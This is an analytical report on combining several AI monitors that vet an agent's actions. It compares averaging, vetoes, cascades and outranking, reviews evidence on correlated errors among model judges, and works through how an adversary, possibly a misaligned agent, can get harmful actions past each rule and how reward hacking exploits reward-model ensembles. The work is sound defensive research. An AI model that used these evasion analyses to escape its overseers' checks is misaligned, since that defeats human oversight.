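| Rule | Recorded as 0 | Left out | Recorded as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, threshold 0.5 | Allow (0.07) | Allow (0.10) | Allow (0.40) |
| Multiplied odds | Allow, whatever the others report | Allow | Block |
| Any alarm | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Ordered, A first | Allow | Allow, because B clears it | Block |
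| Outranking | Allow | Allow | Block |

Averaging allows the deletion in every case, so a company that uses it needs a separate rule for failures. Recording failures as alarms under an any-alarm rule is safer, but they then add up across monitors like other false alarms.

Hasan records a failed call to a language model as 0.5, then drops the highest and lowest of the five models' scores and averages the rest. One failure has little effect. If the other four models give 0.9, the result is still 0.9. If two calls fail and the other three models give 0.9, the result falls to 0.77. But trimming also removes a genuine warning from a single model. If one model gives 0.95 and the other four give 0.05, the result is 0.05.

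A score of 0.5 isn't neutral either, unless half of all actions are harmful. A monitor's failure to return a score can also be evidence about whether an action is harmful. If 20% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones led to an empty reply, an empty reply would multiply the odds of harm by four. To use this evidence, the software has to record failures separately instead of converting them to ordinary scores. For a mandatory check, it is safer to treat an unknown result as a failed check, as Zabolotnii does.

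### Testing a particular set of monitors

A company can test how much the choice of scale matters for its own monitors before labelling any actions. It can build two versions of the combined score, one that averages the monitors' original scores and one that first converts each monitor's scores to percentiles, then set both thresholds to flag the same share of ordinary traffic. If the two versions flag almost the same actions, the choice of scale has little effect on that traffic, although it could still matter for rare kinds of harm.

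If the two versions flag many different actions, the company needs labels to find out which is better. It could fit calibration curves and weights to one month's actions. It could then use a later month's actions to compare the fitted sum with the raw average and with separate thresholds, all at the same false-alarm rate. Reviewers could start with the actions on which the rules disagree. They should count empty replies separately for harmful and harmless actions. Separate thresholds are the better choice unless the fitted sum detects enough additional harmful actions in the later month to justify its extra data and upkeep.

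## What correlated errors do to each rule

Calibration corrects each monitor separately, so it doesn't fix mistakes that several monitors share. If B and C both misread a harmful deletion as routine tidying for the same reason, and each scores it 0.1, a rule that assumes independence treats their shared mistake as two separate pieces of evidence that the deletion is safe. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from language models that answered questions or compared texts, not from monitors that judged an agent's actions.

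### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, language inference, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer and marked every judge right or wrong.

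The correlation between two judges' errors is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors give no information about the other's. Across the 36 pairs of judges it averaged 0.391. Kohli converted this into an *effective number*, which is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the correlated panel. If k judges have errors with variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. An average of n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

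n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges and r = 0.391, n is 2.18.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items and compared the panel's majority vote with its best member. The last column shows how accurate the vote would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

| Task | Effective number | Panel | Best judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
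| Language inference, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Language inference, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Picking the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Picking the better answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers, so comparing the panel with that judge is somewhat unfair to the panel. The comparison with independent voting is harder to dismiss. On the first set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong.

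More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and also tried a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The best result from either closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% on one task but did worse than a plain majority on another. All these methods used only the judges' verdicts, so the results don't show how much graded scores would add.

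Judging whether one sentence implies another is very different from judging whether an agent may delete a directory. The annotators also disagreed about many items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. This can't explain all of them, because the effective number of judges was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

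### Whether different makers make different mistakes

Choosing models from different companies may not stop monitors from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

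These percentages don't apply directly to monitors, because two monitors that are both wrong always agree when the only verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless". The important figure for monitors is how often both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues' main measure doesn't include.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge claims as true or false, and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. The equivalent for monitors is two of them clearing the same harmful action. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, joint acceptance was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, a difference that could easily be chance. Joint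 acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn much more by testing its own pair of monitors than by checking who made them.

Reading activations instead of text did not make errors more independent either. At matched acceptance rates, pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims and pairs of text outputs 13.3%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues did not pair a probe with a text-reading model, the combination that worked well in Anthropic's safeguard.

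Mixing families helped equally little in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research, by contrast, found the highest correlations between models from the same company. The results may differ because Apollo correlated the size and direction of errors in a severity grade, which would pick up a tendency to grade leniently that a right-or-wrong measure can miss.

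Some evidence suggests that deliberately selecting models for diversity helps. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They estimated how much structure two models' answers shared by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress them together. Pairs whose answers shared less structure also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Panels of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable random panels. They leave testing on agents to future work.

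### Averages gain less from each extra monitor

The effective number of independent monitors cannot exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation between the monitors' errors. At a correlation of 0.4, three monitors count as 1.67 independent ones, nine count as 2.14, and adding more cannot raise the total above 2.5. In Kohli's panel, the first five judges provided 90% of the information that all nine did.

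A weighted sum that assumes independence also becomes overconfident, mainly when the monitors agree. The three equally good monitors from the case for adding each have a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If all three return the same verdict on 40% of actions and err independently on the rest, the correlation between any two monitors' errors is exactly 0.4.

| Alarms | Odds of harm multiply by, if independent | Odds multiply by, with 40% shared verdicts |
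|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 31 |

Three alarms are now far weaker evidence of harm, and the absence of any alarm is ten times weaker evidence of safety. One or two alarms mean the same as before, because the monitors can disagree only on the 60% of actions where they err independently. This simple model has the odd result that two alarms are now stronger evidence of harm than three, because three alarms may all come from the same mistake.

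### Vetoes miss more but raise fewer false alarms

A veto fails to stop a harmful action only if every monitor misses it. For two monitors with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of r between their misses, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of harmful actions. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%.

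The same formula gives the rate of shared false alarms. The combined false-alarm rate is the sum of the two monitors' rates minus this shared rate. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless actions, the combined rate is 2.0% if the monitors are independent and 1.6% at a correlation of 0.4.

| Two monitors, either can block | Independent | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed | 1.0% | 4.6% |
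| Harmless actions flagged | 2.0% | 1.6% |

So correlation multiplies the misses by nearly five and removes only a fifth of the false alarms. The false-alarm rate can't fall much, because it can never drop below the 1% that one monitor produces alone. The second monitor still cuts misses from 10% to 4.6%, but it catches about half of what the first one misses, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if their errors were independent.

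Correlation between monitors' errors does not change whether a disputed action is worth blocking, provided that it is equally strong for harmful and harmless actions. Two equally good monitors with miss rate p and error correlation r disagree about a harmful action with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). The formula for harmless actions also contains the factor (1 − r), so correlation makes both kinds of dispute rarer by the same proportion. In the earlier comparison of two reviewers, blocking disputed actions was worthwhile if one harmful action was worse than about 300 needless interventions, and correlation would not change that threshold. Correlation does make it less reassuring when both monitors clear an action.

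### Cascades depend on which errors overlap

In a cascade where the first monitor can only clear actions and the second must confirm its alarms, the system blocks an action only if both monitors flag it. Correlated errors therefore have the opposite effect from the one they have on a veto. With the same two monitors, correlation raises detection from 81% to 84.6%, because more of the second monitor's misses fall on harmful actions that the first has already cleared. But it also raises the share of harmless actions that both flag from 0.01% to 0.41%. The second monitor can't remove false alarms that it shares with the first, and companies usually add a second monitor to remove false alarms.

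An ordered rule can instead pass on the actions that the first monitor finds acceptable or unclear, so that the second can catch harm the first missed. The second monitor adds little when both misread the same harm. In the example, it would catch 90% of the first one's misses if their errors were independent, but it catches 54% at a correlation of 0.4. In a similar calculation for pairs of probes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the less accurate probe exposed, by disagreeing, an average of about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

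A company that runs a cascade also can't see the problem in its logs, because they contain no later-stage scores for the actions that an early stage clears.

### Majorities and outranking count copies as supporters

Any rule that counts supporters is vulnerable when monitors make the same mistake. Two monitors that share a blind spot outvote a third that detects the danger. Outranking protects against this only when the third monitor's objection is strong enough. In the ELECTRE TRI example, three more monitors with scores of 0.1 were enough to overcome A's objection. If those three were near copies of B, the system would allow the deletion without any new information about it. A fixed veto avoids this failure because no number of supporters can override it.

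We can compare the rules using the earlier bell-curve example, in which every monitor can detect every kind of harm and each rule has a combined false-alarm rate of 5%. This time the monitors' scores have a correlation of 0.4, both among harmful actions and among harmless ones, and we reset the thresholds to keep each rule's combined rate at 5%.

| Rule, at a 5% combined false-alarm rate | Detection, independent scores | Detection, scores correlated at 0.4 |
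|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 80% |
| Sum of the scores | 99.6% | 94% |
| One veto or two objections | 98.5% | 92% |
| Alarms from two of three | 98% | 92% |
| Any alarm | 95% | 89% |

Correlated errors leave the order of the rules almost unchanged, but they remove most of the sum's advantage. The any-alarm rule now misses less than twice as many harmful actions as the sum, instead of about 12 times as many. Every rule still detects clearly more harmful actions than one monitor alone.

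### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often all three monitors fail together. The joint bell curve assumed in the last table fixes that rate. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the misses of every pair have a correlation of 0.4, so any two monitors both miss 4.6% of harmful actions. The table below shows two patterns of misses that fit this description.

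| Pattern | All three miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever two monitors miss, so does the third | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Whenever two monitors miss, the third catches it | 0% | 13.8% |
| Independent monitors, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.8% |

A veto misses 4.6% of harmful actions under the first pattern and none under the second. A majority vote misses 4.6% under the first and 13.8% under the second, which is worse than using a single monitor. The effective number of monitors is 1.67 in both cases, so a company that knew only the pairwise correlations could not tell which rule to prefer.

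Kohli measured an average error rate of 32% and an error correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine model judges. Two assumptions reproduce this correlation but give different rates of unanimous error. If the judges copied one shared verdict on 39% of items and otherwise erred independently, all nine would be wrong on 12.7% of items. If the items instead varied smoothly in difficulty, and the judges erred independently at each level of difficulty, a standard model (the beta-binomial) gives 4.7%. All nine were actually wrong on 5.1%, so smoothly varying difficulty describes the panel much better than copying does.

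### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method should be highly reliable if separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

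Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

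Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The table shows how often small groups would have failed, calculated from the published counts and averaged over every possible choice of programs.

| Failures per million cases | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
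| Both of two programs | 13 | 0.36 |
| At least two of three | 37 | 1.1 |
| All three | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

A majority vote among three programs would have failed about 19 times less often than one program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. The shortfall grows with the number of programs that have to fail together. Joint failures were 36 times as common as expected under independence for pairs, and about 7,000 times as common for groups of three.

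This would have been hard to see from the usual summary figures. The average correlation between two programs' failures is only about 0.02, which would make the 27 programs equivalent to about 18 independent ones. But when each program fails only once in 1,400 cases, joint failures would be so rare under independence that even a tiny correlation makes them many times more common. Likewise, the rare misses of very good monitors could coincide far more often than a low correlation suggests.

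One of the faults also shows that a middling correlation can be misleading. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The correlation between the two sets of failures is 0.4, yet comparing the two programs would not have exposed any of the better one's failures.

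Knight and Leveson note that their result applies to one small problem and does not show that N-version programming never works. It is still evidence that using separate developers is not enough to prevent shared faults. The shared faults they examined early on all involved programs from both universities. They also describe railway signalling around Gothenburg, where two separately written programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. This is a veto rather than a majority vote. It works because a stationary train is safe, and an agent can usually wait too. Cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with N-version programming again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

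### Two frozen sensors on Flight 888T

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air when its instruments give conflicting readings, so the Airbus A320 carries three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too high, and flight computers use the readings to keep the pilots from reaching that point.

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) write in *Hands across the sea* that maintenance staff had rinsed dust off the fuselage three days before the crash without covering the sensors. Water entered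 two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude.

*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the BEA's findings, which give the stuck readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Because the two sensors froze at almost the same moment and value, the monitoring system did not warn the crew of a fault. The blockage also disabled the automatic protection against stalling. The aviation site Satcom Guru (2019) blames majority rule for letting the two failed sensors outvote the good one, though the BEA's findings do not describe this as a vote.

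The third sensor was still working. When the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the protection, the shared fault kept it from coming on because it relied on agreement between sensors. The separate stall warning still sounded at close to the correct angle. The two frozen sensors could not have triggered the warning, so one working sensor was evidently enough, as under an any-alarm rule.

The vote was only one cause of the crash. The crew improvised the test at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus specified 14,000. After the warning, the captain applied full thrust while the stabiliser was still set fully nose-up, and lost control. A veto is not always safer in aircraft, however. EASA's *Angle of Attack Sensors*, a directive from the European aviation regulator, describes an Airbus A321 on which two blocked sensors triggered the stall protection when it wasn't needed. The protection pushed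 the nose down, and the crew had to regain control. A veto, which acts on any single alarm, would have let one blocked sensor do the same.

The reactor shutdown system described earlier tolerates this kind of fault better because any two of its four channels can trigger a shutdown. If two sensors stuck at a safe reading, the other two could still shut the reactor down, but if three stuck, the system would fail.

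All three of the aircraft's sensors had gone through the same wash. Monitors can likewise share a cause of failure if they all read the same shortened transcript or trust the same document, even if different companies trained them. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) measured joint failures among monitors that approve an agent's payments and found that wrong approvals tracked the evidence sources that the monitors shared.

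### What to measure on agent monitors

The most useful measurement is how many harmful actions set off no monitor, exactly one, exactly two, and so on. A company could get these counts from the experiment proposed earlier for comparing sums with vetoes, as long as every monitor scores every action, including those that an early stage would normally clear.

These counts can guide the choice of rule. A veto misses harmful actions that set off no alarm. It catches those that set off exactly one, which a majority vote misses, and the graded scores would show how many of those a sum also catches. If most of the missed actions set off no alarm, changing the rule would help much less than adding a monitor that reads different evidence.

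The company would need separate counts for harmless actions, because the monitors' false alarms can overlap much more or much less than their misses. False alarms are easy to study, but their overlap doesn't reliably show whether the monitors miss the same attacks. Among 100,000 harmless actions, two monitors with false-alarm rates of 1% would both flag about 10 if their false alarms were independent and about 400 if the correlation were 0.4.

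Testing whether misses are correlated takes far more effort. An 80% chance of distinguishing a joint miss rate of 4.6% from one of 1% requires about 120 harmful actions, more than twice the 52 real ones that Anthropic had. The number grows quickly for better monitors. To show with 95% confidence that two monitors jointly miss less than 0.1% of harmful actions, a company would need about 3,000 harmful actions with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion about aircraft software, where the required failure rates are so low that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent.

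How the company finds its harmful actions matters as much as how many it has. If investigators look only at actions that some monitor flagged, their data will contain no joint misses, and the monitors will seem to catch every harmful action between them. Auditing random unflagged actions would avoid this, but if one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitors jointly miss 4.6% of those, reviewers would find one joint miss for every 22,000 or so actions. Planting harmful actions takes less work, but the results then depend on whether the planted harm resembles real harm. Statistical methods that estimate error rates from how often models agree on unlabelled data usually assume independent errors, so Gorbett and colleagues warn that they fail when models share mistakes.

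Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. They ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. A company could ask its monitors, in separate calls, whether the user had authorised an action and whether the action went beyond what the user had authorised. If two monitors said yes to both questions, they would share an error.

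The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two monitors that consistently treat an unauthorised deletion as authorised never contradict themselves, and their shared error looks the same as agreement on the truth. When Gorbett and colleagues tested the check and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes the range was 5% to 77%. A high count would be good evidence that a pair of monitors shares errors, but a count of zero would not show that they are independent.

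## What each rule gives up to an adversary

The miss rates used so far are for harmful actions that nobody designed to evade the monitors. An adversary looks for actions that the monitors misjudge, so a mistake that affects one ordinary case in a thousand could affect every case the adversary submits. The adversary may be a person who plants instructions in a file the agent reads, or the agent itself if it pursues a goal its users did not set. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it, if it rewards an agent for actions that the monitors score as safe.

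Adding scores loses its main guarantee against an adversary. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio is the best rule for a known distribution of scores among harmful actions, but an adversary changes that distribution after the company has fitted the rule.

### What has to change before a harmful action passes

Suppose all three monitors recognise a harmful action and each scores it 0.9. For each rule, the table shows a change in the scores that would get the action allowed, using the thresholds from the deletion example.

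| Rule | Change that is enough | Monitors affected | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, threshold 0.5 | The three scores add up to less than 1.5 | Two or three | Just over 1.2 |
| Any alarm, threshold 0.8 | Every score falls below 0.8 | Three | Just over 0.3 |
| Ordered, B first | B falls to 0.2 and clears the action | B only | 0.7 |
| Outranking (ELECTRE TRI) | Two scores fall to 0.55 and the third to 0.84 | Three | About 0.76 |

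Under a veto, the adversary has to lower every monitor's score, but only slightly. Three scores of 0.79 avoid the veto, although their average is far above the averaging rule's threshold. Averaging requires a total reduction four times as large as the veto does, but one monitor can still score the action at 0.9. Under a priority order in which an early stage can clear actions, the adversary can ignore every later monitor. Under outranking, the adversary has to get passing scores from a majority of monitors and also keep the remaining monitor's score below its veto threshold.

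An adversary's chance of success depends on whether the monitors fail together. Suppose an adversary has a 30% chance of fooling each of three monitors, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through is 2.7% if any one alarm blocks the action, 22% if blocking takes two alarms, and 66% in a cascade where any of the three monitors can clear the action. If whatever fools one monitor fools them all, the chance is 30% under all three rules.

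Repeated attempts also raise an adversary's chance of success. If each attempt is independent, a 2.7% chance of getting past the monitors grows to 8% over three attempts and 75% over fifty. A limit on repeated blocks, like the one in Claude Code's automatic mode, could therefore protect a company as much as its choice of rule does. But the limit does little against an adversary who can rehearse on a copy of the monitors, where failures raise no alarm.

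### Many small errors or one large one

The bell-curve example shows how the rules compare against two attacks. The version used here assumes that every monitor can detect every kind of harm and that errors are independent. Each rule again has a combined false-alarm rate of 5%.

In one attack, the adversary tries out ten variants of a harmful action and submits one that passes, if any does. Every monitor's error is drawn anew for each variant. In the other attack, the adversary controls A's score but not B's or C's. It can set A's score to that of a typical harmless action, or to two standard deviations below that.

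| Rule | Ordinary miss rate | At least one of ten variants passes | Misses, A's score looks harmless | Misses, A's score pushed lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 0.4% | 4% | 11% | 47% |
| One veto or two objections | 1.5% | 14% | 8% | 9% |
| Alarms from two of three | 2.0% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Any alarm | 4.6% | 37% | 13% | 13% |

The sum does best against an adversary who searches through many variants, because a variant needs an unusually low total score to pass and the monitors' separate errors tend to cancel. The any-alarm rule does worst, because each monitor needs a high threshold to keep false alarms down, and a variant passes if it scores just below all three thresholds.

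The ranking of the rules changes when the adversary controls one score. Under a sum, an extremely low score from A can offset real alarms from B and C. If A's score were three standard deviations below the typical harmless score, the sum would miss 73% of harmful actions. The other rules treat a very low score the same as a moderately low one, so pushing A's score even lower helps the adversary very little. A company that prefers a sum can get some of the same protection by setting a minimum for each monitor's score.

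These figures are for a case where B and C can still detect the harm, which favours every rule. If only A can detect it, an adversary who fools A defeats both the veto and the sum.

### A monitor under the adversary's control

An adversary who controls a monitor's output can suppress its alarms or raise false ones. The next table again uses yes-or-no monitors with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Each cell gives the combined detection rate, then the combined false-alarm rate.

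| Alarms needed to block | All three honest | One always silent | One always alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2%, 14.3% | 96%, 9.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Two | 89.6%, 0.7% | 64%, 0.25% | 96%, 9.8% |
| Three | 51.2%, 0.01% | 0%, 0% | 64%, 0.25% |

Under the any-alarm rule, one silent monitor does little harm, but one that always raises an alarm stops all work. If the rule requires three alarms, or if the monitors form a cascade in which every stage can clear an action, one silent monitor lets everything through.

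Suppose a system has n monitors and blocks an action when at least k of them raise an alarm. If every uncorrupted monitor flags a harmful action, the system still blocks it with up to n − k monitors silenced. If no uncorrupted monitor flags a harmless action, the system still allows it with up to k − 1 monitors raising false alarms. A company therefore needs at least 2m + 1 monitors to withstand m corrupted monitors of either kind, or three monitors if one is corrupted and five if two are.

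For graded scores, the median gives similar protection. With three monitors, one corrupted score cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. A lone warning from an uncorrupted monitor cannot do so either, so the median for the deletion is 0.1.

A veto that halts all work is easy to notice, but a team that cannot get anything done will be tempted to switch the monitor off, which may be what the adversary wanted. Sending lone alarms to a reviewer keeps work from stopping altogether but fills the review queue. An outsider might have the same effect without controlling the monitor, by making harmless work look alarming. Outranking has the same weakness for any monitor with a full veto. In an equally weighted average of three monitors, however, one corrupted monitor can raise the result by at most a third of a point.

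Engineers have studied the same problem in networks of sensors. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) considers sensors that each send one bit to a central computer, when an adversary has reprogrammed some of them to send false reports. If the fraction of reprogrammed sensors is above a certain threshold, the data give the computer no useful information.

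That fraction is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose each sensor is dishonest with probability α, and the computer cannot tell which ones are. Honest sensors have detection rate d and false-alarm rate f. If the dishonest sensors know the truth and always report the opposite, a sensor raises an alarm with probability (1 − α)d when there is danger and α + (1 − α)f when there is none. The reports become useless when the two are equal, which happens at

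α = (d − f) / (1 + d − f).

This fraction is 43% when sensors detect 80% of dangers (d = 0.8) and raise false alarms 5% of the time (f = 0.05), but only 17% when they detect 30% of dangers and raise false alarms 10% of the time. If dishonest sensors do not know the truth and can only reverse their own observations, the fraction is one half, however good the sensors are.

These fractions don't carry over directly to a company with three monitors, because Kailkhura and colleagues found that results derived for very large networks fail in several small cases. But the example in the table shows a similar effect. If one of three monitors always reports the opposite of the truth, a rule that requires two alarms detects 64% of harmful actions and flags 9.8% of harmless ones, which is worse on both measures than using one honest monitor.

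Unlike the central computer, a company knows which monitor sent each report and can test each monitor with actions whose correct verdict it already knows. Such tests would expose a monitor that is always silent, but not one that is silent only for the adversary's own actions. Two monitors built on the same language model should count as one for this purpose, because tampering with the model could corrupt both.

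### Training against several reward models

The closest evidence on search comes from training language models. A *reward model*, trained on human preferences, scores a language model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well only because the reward model is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a common defence is to combine several reward models.

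Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, set out three ways to combine them. A high reward corresponds to a low risk score, so their methods translate as follows:

- *Mean optimisation* is the average risk score.
- *Worst-case optimisation* takes the lowest reward, which is the highest risk score.
- *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* is the average risk score plus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

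As Coste and colleagues point out, averaging cannot stop a language model from exploiting one faulty reward model, even if the others are accurate. The argument for a veto is that taking the lowest score should prevent this as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer.

The variance penalty falls between the two. The deletion's scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have an average of 0.37 and a variance of 0.14, so the penalised score reaches a threshold of 0.5 when λ is about 0.94. If all three monitors gave an action 0.37, the variance would be zero, so the rule would not block the action at any value of λ.

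None of these methods helps if every reward model makes the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles both during training and for choosing among finished answers. The ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately rather than differing only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members had similar error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this result. Combining unbiased reward models brings training closer to the true goal, but if they share a bias, training converges on the biased average.

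#### How far a search can push the average

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calculates how much a search can gain when a generator produces K candidates and the system picks the one with the best average score from J judges. The equivalent for monitors is an adversary who picks the variant with the lowest average risk score out of K. If each judge's error has variance σ², the error in the average score has variance v, which is σ² divided by the effective number of judges.

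Apart from errors that affect all the candidates equally, the average score overrates the chosen candidate by an expected amount of at most

√(2v log K).

This limit holds if large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. It keeps growing with K, but slowly. For one monitor and 32 variants, it is 2.6σ. Three monitors with independent errors reach the same limit at about 33,000 variants. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they reach it at about 320, and adding more monitors at that correlation can raise this number to at most about 5,800. An adversary who can rehearse easily could try that many variants.

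Disagreement between monitors is a poor sign of this danger. For three monitors, Afrin and Shihab's formulas give the following values, as shares of one monitor's error variance.

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Error left in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The two columns always add up to 1. As the monitors' errors become more alike, their scores agree more and the average becomes less reliable. A company that sends only disputed actions to reviewers, which outranking allows, would therefore send fewer actions when the shared errors are largest.

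Afrin and Shihab also prove that no combining rule can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If three monitors each score an action at 0.1, the action may really be that safe, or all three may have underrated a true risk of 0.6. The scores are the same either way, so every rule must give the same verdict in both cases. Telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such as an investigation of what the action did.

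#### Six rules on the same candidates

Afrin and Shihab then compared six ways of choosing answers to school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was correct on 44 of the 120 test problems.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct answers chosen, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
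| CARE, which models shared influences on the judges | 11 |
| Average of five judges | 12 |
| Lowest of the five rewards | 13 |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights fitted to cancel shared errors | 13 |

Using the lowest reward, the counterpart of a veto, got one more problem right than averaging did, which is not a meaningful difference in a sample of this size. The rules differed more in how much they overrated the answers they chose. The best single judge overrated them clearly more than the average did, and only the weights fitted to cancel shared errors matched the average on this measure. Using five judges instead of one helped more reliably than changing the rule.

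This was a mild test because the generator answered correctly only about 3% of the time and did not learn from the judges' scores or aim at their weaknesses. The system also picked the best of 32 answers, whereas a monitor decides whether one action's score is below a threshold. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents, but the mechanism applies to any search over scores. It applies most directly if a company trains an agent on its own monitors' verdicts, because the monitors then become reward models.

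### A real face with a fake fingerprint

Biometric systems provide evidence on the other kind of attack, in which an adversary controls one score. These systems compare a person's face and fingerprint with stored records and give each a matching score. A high matching score corresponds to a low risk score, and accepting an impostor corresponds to allowing a harmful action. Adding the matching scores lets a good fingerprint match make up for a poor face match. Requiring both to match is an any-alarm rule, since either mismatch leads to rejection.

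An impostor may be able to fool a multimodal biometric system by faking only some of its traits, and each added trait is another point to attack. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010) gave these as reasons to doubt designers' earlier assumption that an impostor would have to fake every trait. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) studied systems in which an impostor successfully fakes one trait. It simulated a perfect copy by giving the fake the same distribution of scores as the real trait. False acceptances rose dramatically under both a weighted sum and the likelihood ratio, according to a summary by Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*.

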